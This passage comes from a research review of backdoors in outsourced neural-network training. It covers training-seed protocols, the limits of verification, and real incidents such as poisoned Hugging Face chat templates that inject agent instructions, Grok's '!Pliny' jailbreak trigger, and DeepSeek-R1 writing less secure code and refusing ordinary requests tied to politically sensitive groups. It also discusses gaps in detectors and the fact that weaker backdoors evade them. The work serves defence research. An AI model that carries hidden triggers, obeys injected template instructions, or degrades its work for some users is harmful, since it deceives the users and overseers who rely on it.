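- **The user supplies the numbers.** The user can choose a seed and specify how the training program must use it. Arun and colleagues already have the user specify the starting weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier knows the full starting state. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the provider shares its own random numbers with the auditor, so the user would have to add this protection.
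- **Several parties generate them together.** The provider picks a secret string of bits and sends the user a commitment to it. The user replies with another random string, and the provider then reveals its own. They add the two strings bit by bit, as in self-correction, and the result is random if either party chose honestly. A provider who dislikes it might refuse to reveal its string, so the user should treat a refusal as a failed check. A group of servers can do the same.
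- **The provider proves that it drew them properly.** The evidence has to concern where the numbers came from, because the numbers themselves can look perfectly random. For instance, the provider could derive them from a public random value that did not exist when it committed to the rest of the training. Nguyen and colleagues use a value of this kind to decide which segments to replay.

The seed should also determine the order of the training examples, because one of the attacks described earlier plants a backdoor by reordering genuine data. A log that only lists the examples in each batch is not enough, so the user has to check that the list follows from the agreed seed. Since accepting any order is unsafe, the attack also weakens one of Srivastava and colleagues' arguments about false rounding records. They reason that such records change a network less than reordering its data does, and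 so pose little risk to a user who would accept any order.

When a provider fine-tunes an existing model, most of the starting weights come from that model. Agreeing on a seed does nothing about a backdoor already in those weights.

### When the provider chooses the method or data

All these protocols compare a training run with a specification, so they do not constrain a provider who writes the specification. Goldwasser and colleagues see this as the more serious limit on verified training. If the provider supplies a dataset with ten poisoned examples, two honest companies will train identical backdoored networks from it, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the provider used all ten. Nguyen and colleagues state that their system verifies whether a run followed its posted plan but does not check how the trainer arrived at it.

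Verification still lets the user inspect the training program, which is usually far shorter than a list of billions of weights. People can read the program and compare it with published methods. Once a proof ties the network to a particular dataset, the provider has to hand over the real data, and the user can search it for poison with methods such as activation clustering.

A system called ZkAudit partly solves the problem of checking training when the provider wants to keep the data private. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a chosen calculation on the hidden data. For example, they could count how often a phrase appears, but they would first need a reason to suspect that phrase.

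## Field reports, surveys and gaps in the research

No confirmed case of a training provider delivering a backdoored network appears to be public. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet turned up in real attacks, and that most disclosed cases of model tampering were academic demonstrations or fairly crude. Tests using TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had not revealed a coordinated attack on any widely used system. However, the detectors often did poorly on networks unlike the ones their developers had worked with, which weakens this evidence.

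Digital Trends covered Paxton-Fear's ten-example attack, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) covered BadBone. Both attacks were laboratory demonstrations, though news stories can give a different impression.

A confirmed case would need a hidden trigger, weights that make the model respond to it, and evidence that someone on the provider's side planted it. The closest incidents each lack at least one of these.

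| Incident | Hidden trigger | In the weights | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files on Hugging Face, 2026 | In some of them | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 and the phrase "!Pliny" | Yes | Apparently | No evidence of it |
| DeepSeek-R1 and political terms, 2025 | Only a change in the odds | Yes | Probably not |
| Sabotage of training at ByteDance | None reported | Unclear | Allegedly |

### Malicious files on public repositories

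*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, all in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, though one person can download a model several times.

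The larger campaign hid a program for controlling Windows computers after the weights, in a part of the file that model software never reads. The attacker later rewrote the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that would unpack the program if the user ran it. In the other campaign, when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

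The second campaign shows that hidden triggers are now used outside laboratories. But neither attacker changed the models' weights, and a user could have found the changes they did make by reading the template or checking the length of the file.

Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and surplus data, so five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how common backdoors are. The tool can also rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would survive. An earlier scanner, Guardian, had examined 4.47 million model versions by 2025, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025). Scans on this scale are practical partly because reading a file's structure takes little computation.

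Scanning the weights of every public model would be slower. Tanveer's scanner took between 6.6 and 146 seconds per model, so one machine would need between eight months and 15 years to scan 3.27 million models, though many machines could share the work. False positives are a bigger obstacle. The scanner labelled all 17 clean models in his test "suspicious", so its results would be of little use. A scan of public repositories would also miss most networks from outsourced training, because a network made for one customer usually goes straight to that customer.

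Attackers can do a lot of harm without training a model. In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's privacy tool and added a script that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attacker may have inflated that number. The security company HiddenLayer exposed the fake, and further analysis found six more repositories with a similar script.

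### Intruders and insiders

A provider's customers also depend on its security and its staff. Reese and colleagues describe work by the security company Wiz, whose researchers got into SAP's platform for training and running AI models and reached customers' private files. Wiz also found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face that gave its researchers access to private models. An attacker with that access could have begun altering the models. Wiz reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them, and its findings show only that an intruder could have gained the same access as the provider.

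The closest reported case of an insider tampering with training involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An intern there allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, according to a Chinese news report that Reuters cited. Few details are public, and those that Reese and colleagues give don't suggest a hidden trigger. The other insider cases they list, at companies including Tesla and Google, involve the alleged theft of code or trade secrets.

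### Two triggers in released models

Dave Banerjee, who studies AI integrity at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an accidental backdoor in xAI's Grok 4. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks on X, and xAI trained Grok on X posts. Afterwards, writing "!Pliny" in a prompt switched off the model's safety rules. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this. If his account of the cause is right, a trigger can pass from public data into a commercial model without its developer noticing. A controlled test would have to rule out other causes, such as the model looking the phrase up online.

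The other case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion weights. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving it 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions that differed only in whom the code was for. One version mentioned a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 answers, and had another language model grade their security. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded, the grader was 91% accurate at recognizing vulnerable code.

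When the instructions mentioned no customer, 19% of the answers had security flaws. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the two figures give 43%, or about eight percentage points. There were only 250 answers for each version of the instructions, so chance could move the Tibet figure by about five points either way. The Tibet result also appears to be the largest of many comparisons, and singling out the largest tends to exaggerate an effect. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several related terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

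DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Training a model to comply could teach it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association could affect its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, the flaw is closer to a natural trojan than to a planted one.

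The numbers also fit a side effect better than a planted backdoor. Nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw, so an attacker could not rely on the effect. Still, DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and CrowdStrike did not publish its finding until November, even though many researchers were examining the model. A programming test without the political terms would not have revealed the dependence.

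### What the lack of reports is worth

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a real case would have been to become public. Let q be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that some provider has delivered a backdoored network. Let r be the chance that the public would have heard about it by now if so. Given that there has been no report, the probability becomes

q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

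If q is 10%, the silence lowers the probability to about 1% when r is 90%, but only to 9.5% when r is 5%.

For a backdoor in a private network, r is probably low. The attacker has to use the trigger, and the victim has to notice the harm, trace it to the network and then make it public. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance, r would be about 6%. Tracing the harm may be the hardest step, because a loan classifier that approves a bad application because of a backdoor looks like one that has made an ordinary mistake. Similarly, Banerjee writes that the most successful sabotage operations between states are the ones nobody hears about, since victims are reluctant to admit to them and attackers have no reason to publicize them.

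People should be more likely to find and report a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, because more of them might set off the trigger by accident and researchers can study the weights. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence about widely shared models than about networks that a provider trains for one customer.

### How likely is a dishonest provider?

A large cloud company seems unlikely to do this, because it would risk its reputation and contracts with thousands of customers, probably for a small gain from manipulating one network. Attackers outside the company have easier options, as the fake OpenAI tool illustrates. According to earlier work cited in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), real attacks on AI systems have so far not needed to be as complex as academic ones.

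Concern for its reputation can influence a company's own decisions, but it does much less to deter an intruder, or an employee who expects to get away with planting a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues point to two attacks on ordinary software: the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. In both, attackers exploited users' trust in an established product. Boisvert and colleagues add that a few large companies supply much of the AI industry, so a compromise at one could reach thousands of businesses.

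Whether an attacker has an easier method than a backdoor depends on the goal. Malware is simpler for stealing passwords but less suitable for getting particular loans approved, where a backdoor may leave no trace on the bank's computers beyond the altered decision. A training provider also does not have to break in, because it already controls the training.

Banerjee is unsure how much simple backdoors matter. A backdoor that reacts to a common feature, such as American coding habits, could do enormous damage, but he thinks testers would probably notice it before release. One that reacts to an obscure piece of text is easier to hide but affects only the few programs that contain the text. An attacker could get around this by inserting the text into programs they had already broken into. Banerjee worries more about future models that pursue an attacker's aims without a trigger.

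This trade-off protects the general public better than it protects the customer of a dishonest provider. A provider that trains a network for one bank needs the backdoor to work only at that bank, so it can use a very rare trigger without losing reach. For most customers of a large company, a deliberate attack by the company still seems unlikely to us, and a compromise of its systems more plausible, though nobody has the data to estimate either probability.

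### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys can show how many organisations are exposed to the threat, but not how many have encountered it. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 201 of whom answered every question. They recruited participants through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts, so the sample is not random. About half the participants worked at organisations that already had AI models in production.

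Of the participants, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and 24.3% said they use no third-party models. Boisvert and colleagues also cite a McKinsey report in which 72% of technology organisations used open-source models. None of these figures measures how many organisations pay a provider to train a network for them.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the assumptions in 32 research papers on backdoors. In 20 of these papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the data and the inputs to the finished model, which an attacker needs to use a trigger. Others took data from public sources, where an outsider might plant examples, but the share they took was rarely in the range that the papers studied. Grosse and colleagues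 conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker.

That criticism is fair when the attacker is outside the company. An outsourced training provider can alter all the training data, so the same papers understate how much control the provider has over the data.

The survey also asked participants how relevant AI security is and whether they had experienced an attack, but its main findings concern access to data and models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a survey of 62 people about the safety of loading shared models, where the concern is malicious code in the file. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked participants whether they had encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project, and how severe it was. A "yes" could mean a data leak, a stolen model or a backdoor.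 These studies don't establish how organisations rank backdoored models among their worries.

### Who the attacker is in the research

The most useful overview is a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, published at nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. They sorted the defences by when the defender acts:

- **After training:** nearly 60%. The defender receives a finished network, as a user of outsourced training does.
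- **During training:** 33%. The defender runs the training and suspects the data.
- **Before training, or at several stages:** most of the rest.

At least a third of the defences assume that an outsider poisoned the data, so they don't help someone whose provider did the training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a recent example, assumes an attacker who can change only the dataset and a defender who has full control over the training.

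The 60% overstates how much research deals with a dishonest provider, because a defence for finished networks may still be tested only against attacks that an outsider could carry out. According to Reese and colleagues, poisoning data is the most common way of planting backdoors in the literature on attacks. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often test defences against BadNets and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Both attacks date from 2017 and work by poisoning data, so these tests leave out everything else a provider can change.

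Some papers do give the attacker full control. In *ArcGen* (2025), the attacker runs the whole training process and the defender has only black-box access. However, the defender knows what kind of data the provider used and, as with MNTD, needs the computing power to train many other networks for comparison. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) instead assumes that the defender has no data, although a real user would normally have a held-out set.

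*DeBackdoor* (2025) studies a situation closer to the user's. The defender receives one network that it can run but not inspect, has very few clean examples, and must decide before deployment. However, the defender knows some general types of trigger to look for. The clean examples come from the attacker, and in that respect the defender is worse off than a user who kept a held-out set.

It is unclear how many defences work with only the resources a real user has. Abad and colleagues found that many need additional models, which the defender often has to train from scratch, and that many others need clean examples from the original training set. They consider both requirements unrealistic in many settings. A user who supplied the training data would have the clean examples, unlike someone who downloaded the network.

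### What the tests cover

Most of the 183 papers are about images, and text became a common subject only from 2022. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the networks are ResNets or similarly modest in size, and the triggers are usually visible patches.

For about 58% of the defences, researchers considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that researchers "almost never" run such tests, but their own count contradicts this. The count also overstates security, since researchers who considered one such attacker did not necessarily try the strongest one.

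The papers often leave out information a user would need before applying a defence. Fewer than half report clean accuracy, about 5% report how long the defence takes, and most do not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments, using more than 170 days of computing time. Several defences did well on MNIST, but on ImageNet-1K most either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. For instance, NAD, the distillation method with mixed results in the removal experiments, was among the best on MNIST but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

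Only one defence, Meta-Sift, worked well on the large dataset, keeping accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and cutting attack success to 1% or less. It works on the data before training begins, which is a drawback for users who outsource training. Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. But a user who doesn't know the trigger would have little basis for choosing better settings, so the default results may be a fair guide to what that user would get.

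Shared benchmarks make results easier to compare, but they do not remove these limits. Abad and colleagues say that BackdoorBench evaluates only 12 defences under a narrow range of assumptions about the attacker. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models, covers a wider range of attacks, which Reese and colleagues list as poisoned data, altered weights, manipulation of the model's internal activity, and attacks on its step-by-step reasoning. A dishonest provider would be well placed to alter the weights. The benchmark's results suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors, and that even a backdoor with a low success rate can make jailbreaks much more effective.

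### Gaps that TrojAI left

Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI covered the following areas only partly or not at all:

- language models with more than about seven billion weights
- models trained to reason at length before answering
- agents
- audio and speech
- triggers that adapt to their circumstances, and backdoors that use cryptography
- backdoors that enter during later stages of training, such as learning from human feedback

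Other researchers have since started to study some of the items on this list. ToxScreen included models with up to 70 billion weights, and Boisvert, Huang and their colleagues planted backdoors in agents. But the ToxScreen researchers assumed that the user already knew what behaviour to look for, and the agents ran on models with at most eight billion weights. The frontier models that companies now use as agents combine several items on the list, so a good result on one item is weak evidence about them.

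Reese and colleagues also want detectors that need little or no data, theory that explains why some backdoors are harder to find, and repairs with a guarantee. They ask for better ways to tell planted backdoors from natural ones, which matters particularly to a user with a contract, who may need to show that the provider was at fault.

Another gap is in testing detectors on backdoors that work only some of the time. Researchers usually test them on backdoors that almost always succeed, but an attacker may not need such a reliable backdoor. If a trigger works 40% of the time and the attacker can try it five times, with independent results, the chance of at least one success is 92%.

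TrojAI's evaluators tried existing detectors on networks they had left out of the official rounds because the backdoors were too weak. For models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. Detection got much worse for larger language models. Four detectors that had ranked the models in the April 2024 round perfectly had widely varying scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to establish how large the drop is, but a provider could easily weaken a backdoor on purpose.
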